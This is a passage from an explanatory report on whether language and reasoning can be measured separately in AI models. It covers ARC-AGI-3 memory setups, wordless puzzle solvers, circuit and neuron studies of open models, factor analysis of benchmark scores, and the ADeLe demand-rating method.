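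OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record got too long, to replace the older part with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much. ARC Prize later adopted the same two features in the Provider Adapter setup for OpenAI's models. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves.

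ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter, but in the Standard setup the score at maximum effort is more than three times the score at low effort, perhaps because a model that can't see its earlier thinking has to redo it. The adapter raises the score by more than 60 points even with effort set to none (first row), when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Much of that gain may come from summarising old moves instead of deleting them.

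GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, 70.3% and 100%, come from the same model playing the same kind of games. The 30-point difference can't be a difference in how well the model is able to reason. One way to describe it is to add a factor to the both-needed formula:

P(correct) = P(remember what it has learned) × P(solve, given that)

If the adapter removes all memory problems, the second factor is about 1 and the Standard score implies that the first is about 0.7. These estimates are rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores also fall when a model solves a level slowly. But anyone who treated the 70.3% as a measure of reasoning would blame reasoning for errors that disappear when the model can remember its own plans.

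Whether memory should count toward the score depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a system learns to handle something new. It believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can) should succeed with the Standard setup. Deciding what to write down is part of learning an unfamiliar job, but it also depends partly on expressing oneself clearly, so the Standard setup brings something close to a language skill back into a test without words.

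The adapter score is a better guide to what a model can work out when it has access to its earlier thinking. It has drawbacks for comparing models, because each company's features differ and the leading models all score close to 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard setup and probably about 2 points behind with the adapters. Unlike the hand-built one in the Duke test, the adapter contains no strategies for particular games.

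Some of the errors ARC Prize found in the spring may need another look. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one action rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. If the software deleted the model's thoughts after each move, Opus may no longer have had access to the first fact when it found the second, so the error may not be the plain failure of reasoning it appears to be. OpenAI demonstrated this problem only for its own model, so how much it affected Anthropic's is uncertain.

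Once it could keep its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### Reasoning without general language ability

Some programs reason with no general language ability. A logic solver takes a formula in a strict notation and looks for a way to make it true. It assumes that one statement is true, works out what follows, and goes back to try the opposite if it meets a contradiction. A planner takes a formal description of a situation, a goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

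Given the right notation, such programs can be far more dependable than a language model. If someone writes Jiang and Zhai's ordering problem as a list of pairs, a few lines of code can put 1,024 people in order every time, and wording can't affect the result. But a person or another program has to write the list first, and Forbus and Kyllonen, who wrote the OECD's Problem-solving scale, consider that the harder step.

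DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned more of its skill on its own. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games or written advice, and it improved by playing against itself. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. The developers trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero outplayed the strongest existing programs in all three.

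In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the system has to find the rules as well as follow them. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its top paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which describes a network for solving these puzzles that has only 7 million parameters. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that mistook a candle for a matchstick, has about 240 times as many. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that the network, which was not trained on ordinary text, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

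Later systems of this kind did better. Cognizant's AI lab trained a 75-million-parameter model only on ARC data, in a little over four hours on one graphics chip. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant attributes this partly to a design that preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which is lost when they are written out as text. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model that got 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

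A system can solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short sets of instructions that turn each example's first grid into its second. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. People can inspect every step of its reasoning, none of which is in a human language.

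These systems show that a machine can have some kinds of reasoning ability without knowing any language. They can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, but they couldn't tell that "the dogs are asleep" is grammatical and "the dogs is asleep" isn't. They are also the best evidence that ARC-AGI puzzles don't require language. Inspecting the puzzles suggests this, and a system that solves some of them without knowing any language proves it for those puzzles.

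The same results make a high ARC-AGI-1 score weaker evidence of general reasoning. Cognizant's model, which can only do grid puzzles, did about as well on the public puzzles as o3 did on the private ones in 2024, so specialised training is evidently enough to reach that level.

None of these systems shows that general reasoning can exist without language. People chose the notation for the planner, the rules for AlphaZero and the training puzzles for the tiny networks, and each system works only within the domain they set up for it. Diagnosing an illness or settling a contract dispute involves facts and distinctions that people mostly record in words, and nobody has built a wordless system that can do both.

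The small networks also remain well behind on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 8% to 36% compared with 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though on partly different sets of puzzles. Language may help with the harder rules, but leading language models are also vastly larger and have had far more training of every kind, including in reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much language contributes. ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for work up to the end of June 2026, to a system that combines the two approaches. A small open language model turns the state of a game into Python variables, writes code to examine them, and chooses its next move from the results.

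## Whether models use separate mechanisms for language and reasoning

The small grid-puzzle networks reason without knowing any language. A leading language model can both reason and use language, and it might use the same internal parts for each or different ones. If the parts were the same, it would be less clear what separate tests of language and reasoning measure. Researchers have looked inside open models to see whether the parts differ, often using the human brain as a guide. They have found a fair amount of separation, with the clearest evidence in larger models. But the parts they identify with language seem mostly to control the grammar of the output, and none of their experiments shows whether a given wrong answer came from misreading or from bad reasoning.

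### The evidence from people

Mahowald and colleagues rely partly on brain scans. To find the brain's language network, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and then lists of made-up words, and look for the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas are usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They are active when people listen, read, speak or write, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a separate "multiple demand" network that responds to mathematics, some forms of logic and unfamiliar problems.

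The other evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Some who have only a few words left can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. This is stronger evidence than the scans because it shows that people can do these things with hardly any language.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended both kinds of evidence, from brain scans and from patients with aphasia, to logic. In one task, people in a scanner saw the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged easy and hard logical arguments with similar wording, so that the difference in brain activity would reflect the reasoning and not the reading. The language network responded little or not at all to the extra reasoning. Two patients with severe aphasia, who scored no better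 than chance at understanding sentences, got 25 and 26 out of 30 on puzzles about patterns of shapes. They didn't attempt the logical arguments, which were in words.

Other studies of aphasia, however, link language impairment to worse reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that patients with worse language tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests, including puzzles made of shapes. The review *Inner Speech* describes a study of 107 people with strokes in the left half of the brain. Those with aphasia did worse than the others, especially on puzzles that required working out relations instead of matching patterns by eye. One explanation, according to another review, *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, is that people silently use language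 to solve such puzzles.

These findings are compatible with the results from Kean and colleagues' two patients, which show that an adult can solve these puzzles with very little language. Language may still help people reason, and a large stroke can damage areas for reasoning as well as areas for language.

Some critics object to the approach. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) mention two of these objections. Murphy and Woolnough think the case depends too heavily on brain scans, and Forkel and Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues from linguistic theory that language creates thoughts and that expressing them is not its function.

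The evidence also concerns adults, and Kean and colleagues don't address whether children need language to acquire logical concepts or learn to reason. That question is more relevant to language models, which get much of their reasoning ability from text. Even if a trained model reasons without its language mechanisms, it may have needed language to learn to reason.

### How researchers find a circuit

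A language model consists of layers of components. Some, called attention heads, move information between positions in the text, and others, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process the information at each position. For a given input, each component produces numbers, called activations, and passes them to components in later layers. A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that is enough to do a particular task.

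Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with pairs of inputs. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should prefer "is". For each connection, they estimated how much the preference for "are" would change if the connection carried the signal from the second sentence. They kept the connections with the largest effects and gave all the others the signal from the second sentence. If the model still prefers "are", the connections they kept are enough for the task. They measured this as

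faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the whole model's score on the task, m_0 is its score when every connection carries the wrong signal, and m_C is its score when only the circuit carries the right one. Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and it is 0.8 for the whole model, −0.8 with the wrong signal everywhere and 0.6 with the circuit. Then the faithfulness is 1.4/1.6, or 0.875. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

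This is a stricter test than setting some units to zero and checking whether performance falls, which is how earlier researchers claimed to find a language network in models. Hanna and colleagues object that activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing them can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to language.

### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks were making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing "he" or "she", using words like "ever" that need a negative context, naming categories (roses are a type of flower), and forming plurals of made-up words. The functional tasks were working out who receives a gift, remembering which object is in which box, reporting an object's colour, completing a date so that a war ends after it starts, and naming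 capital cities.

Only the task about dates counts as formal reasoning. The others require knowledge or keeping track of a situation, so the experiment is a better test of whether grammar and word meaning are separate from other abilities than of whether language is separate from reasoning. Hanna and colleagues also tried simple sums in one model, and the circuit for sums had little in common with any of the others.

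They compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task does another. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

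Two formal circuits overlap only slightly more than a formal circuit and a functional one do. If these models had a single language network like the one in the brain, formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with functional ones. Much of the observed overlap comes from the MLPs, which all appear in every circuit.

The second measure does show a divide. Circuits do better on other tasks of their own kind, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The grouping became clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons (the small computing units inside components). Still, a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's normal performance on another formal task (a faithfulness of 0.11).

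The two measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, however much it contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20. Their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. The first circuit will do the second circuit's task fairly well if those 20 connections account for most of the performance on that task, but it will fail if they contribute almost nothing. Formal circuits may therefore share a few important connections with each other, while a formal and a functional circuit may share mostly unimportant ones.

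Hanna and colleagues consider both overlap and cross-task faithfulness useful. Overlap is closer to what brain scans show, while cross-task faithfulness takes into account how important each connection is. But a circuit can also do well on another task because it happens to leave out connections that normally work against the right answer.

Another reason for the low overlap may be that models have several mechanisms for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested 67 English sentence patterns in seven models. For each pattern, they found the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Patterns that involve different kinds of agreement, such as "the dogs are" and "these dogs", shared 15% to 23% of these units on average, while agreement patterns shared only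 6% to 8% with other patterns. Patterns involving quantifiers shared very few units even with each other, as did patterns involving irregular word forms. "Formal competence" may therefore cover several skills that a model handles separately, in which case a single score for language would combine them.

### Separation in larger models

Finding circuits takes a lot of compute, and Hanna and colleagues' method only worked for models of up to about 8 billion parameters. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied a less compute-intensive method to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

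They also used pairs of inputs, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored each neuron as

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

A neuron gets a high score if it responds differently to the two problems and the difference affects the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top-scoring 0.1%, which was about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas.

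They then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. To disable a neuron, they gave it the activation it would have had on the altered version of the new problem. These are the average falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons disabled | Other tasks in the same area | Tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
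| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern holds in all six models, although the result for social reasoning isn't statistically significant on its own. The pattern doesn't seem to come from the choice of tasks, because GPT-2, an old and very small model that fails at most of the reasoning tasks, shows only a weak split between language and everything else. On these tasks, the division between language and reasoning is much sharper than the one Hanna and colleagues found.

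The separation between areas looks less sharp when more neurons are counted. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, tasks in the same area share 14.1% and tasks in different areas share 10.2%. Disabling the top 5% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered accuracy by 43 points within an area and by nearly 17 points in other areas. The most important neurons are therefore specialised, but many of the rest are used in several areas.

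A more serious limitation is that the method misses most of the processing involved in reading the question. "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition" require nearly the same parsing. Neurons that do this parsing have about the same activation in both cases, so they score near zero. Han and colleagues also measured importance only at the last position before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the question.

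One of their logic problems begins "All chefs are doctors. Some writers are not doctors", and a model can hardly judge what follows without understanding those sentences. Kean and colleagues left their written arguments out of the patients' tests for this reason. Yet when Han and colleagues disabled the models' language neurons, average accuracy on the non-language tasks fell by less than half a point, even though many of those tasks were in ordinary English. Either the models don't need these neurons to understand a question, or enough other neurons serve the same function.

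The language neurons seem to matter more for producing correct grammar. Han and colleagues switched off a larger set of them while Qwen2.5-32B compared a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, so it had evidently understood the question. When they switched off the neurons for physical reasoning instead, the model wrote well-formed sentences but reached the wrong conclusions. This is only one question, but it fits the other results.

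Han and colleagues therefore separate reasoning from grammatical form, but the both-needed formula requires separating reasoning from understanding the problem. They also kept only problems that a model answered correctly in both versions, so their results don't explain why models fail. The six models include no reasoning models, whose written steps may tie language and reasoning more closely together.

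### Removing the signals of a particular language

Models also have activations that depend on which language they are processing, but these are hard to locate. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an experiment that disabled the units most specific to Chinese or to English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but disabling the English units had a much less consistent effect. This contrast between the two languages reversed under another measure of importance.

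Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested whether such signals interfere with reasoning. They averaged a model's activations for questions in each of 11 languages, and separated what the averages have in common from the directions in which they differ. They then subtracted those directions as the model worked:

ĥ = h − λMMᵀh

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the columns of M are the language-specific directions. MMᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions, and λ sets how much of it to remove. If h were (3, 4) and the first number carried the language signal, removing all of the signal would give (0, 4) and removing half would give (1.5, 4). In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues removed the signal in the middle layers and restored it in higher layers.

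They tried this on ten open models, most of them reasoning models. Average scores on MGSM, the translated school mathematics problems, rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten. Scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge also rose, by up to about 6 points. The smallest gains could be noise, since the unaltered Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.4% on MGSM in one table and 55.8% in another. But noise alone would rarely produce a rise in all ten models.

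Removing the signals from the upper layers often made models answer in the wrong language. The upper layers evidently need these signals to produce words in the language of the question, while the middle layers can do much of their processing without them.

The subtraction removes only what distinguishes one language from another, so grammatical knowledge and word meanings that the languages share can remain. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on language. The subtraction also moved the activations for other languages toward those for English, and the more Zhao and colleagues removed, the more often models answered in English. The models may have done better because they treated the questions more like English ones.

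The method did little to improve Swahili scores. Qwen3-4B scored 32.0% on MGSM's Swahili problems before the subtraction and 32.4% after it, a gain of one correct answer out of 250. Across the ten models, the change in Swahili ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.2. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' English translations raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 29.3% to 88.0%, though on a different benchmark, PolyMath.

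The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-4B hasn't learned what many of the Swahili words mean. Subtracting a signal can reduce interference, but it can't supply missing meanings the way a translation can. So language could still be a large part of the problem even if the subtraction yields only a small gain.

### Separate mechanisms and separate scores

Even if a model had completely separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, a word problem would require both, so a low score alone would not show which was weak. Kean and colleagues' patients are an extreme case. They reasoned well about shapes but would presumably have scored little better than chance on a written logic test, and that score would have been almost useless for judging their reasoning.

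Researchers can score language and reasoning separately even if a model uses the same mechanisms for both. Kang and colleagues' comparison changes the model's input, so it would reveal misreading even in a model that used all the same neurons for both abilities.

Evidence of separation makes it more plausible that one ability can improve without the other. If developers can change the neurons for arithmetic while leaving those for grammar mostly alone, it makes sense to ask which of the two has improved. Han and colleagues provide good evidence of separation for grammar, but much less for understanding.

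To find out why a model gets a particular problem wrong, researchers could replace its activations for the question with activations from a clearer version of the same question. If the model then answered correctly, misreading would be the likely cause. Kang and colleagues' classifier for misread questions is a step in this direction, though only for small models.

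## Separating abilities statistically from benchmark scores

Researchers can look inside open models, but for most leading systems they have little more than benchmark scores. They use two statistical methods to try to separate abilities using these scores. Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities that could explain a table of results. Demand rating estimates how much each question requires of abilities such as comprehension, logic and knowledge. Factor analysts have found separate factors for comprehension and reasoning in one set of models and a strong general factor in another. Demand ratings have shown that several well-known "reasoning" benchmarks mostly test something else, but they separate reasoning from knowledge better than from language.

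### Why abilities that rise together look like one

Factor analysis begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. It treats every score as a sum:

score = test average + loading × factor + error

A factor is a hidden quantity with one value for each model, and a loading is how strongly a test depends on that factor. If there are several factors, each one's value is multiplied by the test's loading on it, and the products are added together. Tests whose scores rise and fall together across models get high loadings on the same factor. The researcher then names the factor based on what those tests have in common.

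Here is an invented table with two language tests and two reasoning tests:

| Model | Grammar | Word meanings | Logic | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 50 | 55 |
| E | 90 | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| F | 90 | 95 | 20 | 10 |
| G | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 |

Suppose A to E are successive models from one company, which improved both language and reasoning each time. Across the five models, every test correlates perfectly with every other. A single factor, running from −2 for A to +2 for E, reproduces all 20 scores. The grammar score, for instance, is 70 + 10 × factor, and the logic score is 40 + 10 × factor. An analyst would find one ability, even if the company had improved grammar with more text and logic with a separate kind of training.

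The analyst then adds model F, which is fluent but reasons badly, and model G, which reasons well but isn't fluent. The two language tests still correlate perfectly with each other, and so do the two reasoning tests, but the correlation between a language test and a reasoning test drops from 1 to 0.11. The analyst now needs two factors, although models A to E haven't changed. Factor analysis can show that two abilities vary separately among the models in the table, but it can't show that they could never vary separately.

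Some researchers use a related method called principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and the next captures as much as possible of what remains. For all seven models, with the tests rescaled to vary equally, the first component is the sum of the four tests and accounts for 56% of the variation. The second is the difference between the language tests and the reasoning tests, and accounts for the other 44%. Calling the first component "general ability" would be misleading, because the table contains two nearly unrelated abilities. An analyst can re-express the same two components as a language factor and a reasoning factor, a step called rotation, and the scores alone don't determine which description is right.

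### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. News summarisation and reading-passage questions loaded on a factor they called comprehension. A grammar test and tasks that involved predicting the next piece of text loaded on core language modelling. GSM8K and abstract pattern problems loaded on reasoning. GSM8K loaded 0.96 on reasoning and almost zero on the other two factors.

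Core language modelling is close to formal linguistic competence. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Comprehension correlated more strongly with reasoning, at 0.51. The studies of model internals also provided good evidence that grammar is separate from reasoning, but much less evidence that understanding is.

Burnell and colleagues describe the statistical fit as somewhat poor, as expected with 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors. They also admit that naming factors is partly subjective. A task of classifying toxic comments, which they had labelled comprehension, loaded mainly on reasoning, and one deductive reasoning task loaded almost equally on all three factors.

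A more serious problem is that two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning factor, calculated from the squared factor scores in the paper. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, while the next model scored 1.0 and 23 of the 29 models scored between 0 and −0.6. The factor therefore mostly reflects whatever set those two apart. That may have been reasoning, but they were also the largest models in the sample that developers had trained both to follow instructions and to give answers people liked.

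Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests of reasoning, quantitative knowledge, other knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores correlated positively, with strong evidence for a general factor like the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests. They also describe a narrower factor that combines knowledge with reading and writing, so language was partly distinct from the general factor but not separate from knowledge.

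The two studies were only months apart. Researchers who later reviewed them thought the studies most likely reached different conclusions because they used different samples of models. The tests also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) broke down the scores of about 100 public models into a few components. They proposed that model families share these dimensions of capability and differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. Their claim is about how many numbers are needed to describe the models. The components needn't match language and reasoning, as the invented table shows.

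All three studies predate the spread of reasoning models. Reasoning training could make a separate factor easier to find if it produces models that read equally well but differ widely in reasoning ability.

### Rating what each question demands

Researchers can also decide in advance which abilities to look for. *FAC²E* (2024) separates tests of linguistic knowledge, such as grammar, from tests of modelling the physical and social world. It counts understanding a story as world modelling, so its language category is close to formal competence.

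*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) introduces ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method that rates individual questions instead of whole tests on 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive abilities, including verbal comprehension, verbal expression, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

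Verbal comprehension here means understanding text, stories or other meaningful content, and logical reasoning means applying rules or systematic steps to premises. These are fairly close to L and R in the earlier formulas.

Each dimension runs from 0, meaning that the question doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 or more. Higher levels mean that fewer people could answer the question. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a sample of 1,000 people would almost certainly include someone who could answer it, and at level 4 if that would take a sample of 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns the levels using a written guide that describes each level and gives three examples of it. A 2025 preprint of the work reports nearly 290,000 ratings, for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

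One of the questions is an evidently medical one about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it level 3 for both verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, level 2 for quantitative reasoning, level 4 for knowledge of natural science, and level 5 for knowledge of applied science, which includes medicine.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their logic level and work out the share the model gets right at each level. They leave out any question rated higher on another dimension. The question about the 58-year-old man needs so much medical knowledge that it counts only as a level 5 question in applied science. If the model gets it wrong, the estimates for comprehension and logic therefore don't change, which seems right.

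But suppose the question needed less specialised knowledge, so that its highest ratings were the 3s for comprehension and logic. The rule keeps ties, so the question would count towards both. A wrong answer would lower both estimates, whether the model had misread the question or reasoned badly about it. Telling the two apart would take many questions that are hard to read but easy to reason about, and many of the opposite kind. Zhou and colleagues say questions with only one demand are rare in existing benchmarks and recommend adding purer ones.

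They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results for each dimension:

P(correct at level d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (d − a)))

Here s is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, defined as the level at which it gets half the questions right. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If s were 1, it would get 79% of level 3 questions right and 33% of level 5 questions.

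The model's overall score on the 3,785 questions behind that curve was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would push the score below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3, because the share correct at each level wouldn't change. The estimate also uses only that model's own answers, so adding models F and G to ADeLe doesn't change the other models' profiles, whereas adding them to a factor analysis can change the factors for every model.

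Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, including six reasoning models, four of which were small models trained on output from DeepSeek's R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. The reasoning models did clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at picking out relevant information and at questions about what people think, though there were only about 300 of those questions. Zhou and colleagues don't single out verbal comprehension for such gains. This is some evidence that reasoning improved more than comprehension, but the estimates of comprehension and logic rest partly on the same questions.

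### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model, using that model's results and the 19 ratings for each question. They tested it on new questions from tasks used in training, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. They also tried predictors with less information, and a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question.

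The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
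| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full set of ratings does best on unfamiliar material. Its predicted probabilities are also realistic, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average.

Of the 19 ratings, logical reasoning is among the six most useful for prediction, while verbal comprehension ranks second from last. The low rank could mean that these models seldom failed because they misread the questions, but it could also result from how Zhou and colleagues measured usefulness. They shuffled one rating at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened, which undervalues any rating that overlaps with others. If questions that are hard to read are usually hard in other ways too, the predictor can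 do without the comprehension rating even when misreading causes many of the errors.

They also tried a formula that needs no training, which bears on whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. For each dimension, they convert the difference between the model's ability and the question's demand into a probability, then average the probabilities. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in comprehension and 2 in logic, and a question demands 3 and 4. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and their ordinary average is 0.50, as in a compensatory score. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.32, because the weaker ability lowers it more, as in a both-needed score. Over the 15 models, both kinds of average predicted success equally well, at 0.74, and a compromise between them reached 0.76. Spray and colleagues' simulations had already suggested that compensatory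 and both-needed models would be hard to tell apart from results alone.

### What "reasoning" benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests before any model takes it. The Civil Service Examination, a set of questions meant to measure logical reasoning, made considerable demands on nearly every dimension except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which was supposed to test only logical and spatial reasoning, also drew on other abilities.

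GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, is a more prominent case. AI companies often cite it as evidence of reasoning, although its creators didn't design it specifically for that. Its questions mostly demand reasoning at around level 3 but much higher levels of knowledge. GPQA Diamond, the harder subset that companies usually report, needs slightly less reasoning than the full set. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by learning more science. SuperGPQA, which covers hundreds of disciplines, is also mainly a test of knowledge.

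In other benchmarks, language makes up part of the difficulty. RIMO has olympiad problems in two versions, one that asks for a number and one that requires a proof. The RIMO paper attributes models' lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the proofs need only moderately more reasoning, but noticeably more comprehension and especially more verbal expression. The marking also differs, because the proof marker stops at the first flawed step. Some of the drop may therefore come from difficulty writing proofs, though a flawed step may also reflect bad reasoning.

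The size of a problem can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, and kept adding discs. Performance eventually collapsed, which they took as evidence of a limit on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that extra discs mainly raise the volume rating, while the reasoning ratings stay at roughly 2 to 4. A person who could solve the puzzle with five discs might also make a mistake with fifteen. However, keeping track of a long solution is arguably part of reasoning, and classifying it as volume settles that disputed question by definition.

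Some disputes about whether models reason at all come from comparing tests of different difficulty. One of the small models trained on R1's output scored close to 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of a set of olympiad problems called OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the harder half. GSM8K's reasoning demands are low, while OlymMATH's are mostly around level 3 in the easier half and closer to level 4 in the harder half. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model reasons, depending on whether they looked only at GSM8K or only at the hardest problems. Cambridge Judge Business School's account of the work, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), describes the two sides as partly right about different levels of difficulty.

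This explains why the scores disagree, but not how the model got its right answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models were imitating solutions from their training data. A model that did this well enough would reach a respectable level on the logic scale. The atypicality rating helps a little, because a model that relies on familiar material should do worse on unusual questions, but the rating is only GPT-4o's estimate of how unusual a question is.

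The profiles are also out of date. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, and the best models already had a fair chance of success even at level 5, so current leading models would probably exceed the top of the scale. To extend it, Zhou and colleagues suggest a second guide that would divide the questions now rated 5 or more into further levels. Older models' profiles would hardly change, so the scales would suit tracking progress better than a benchmark on which every model eventually scores 100%.

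### A language model as the judge

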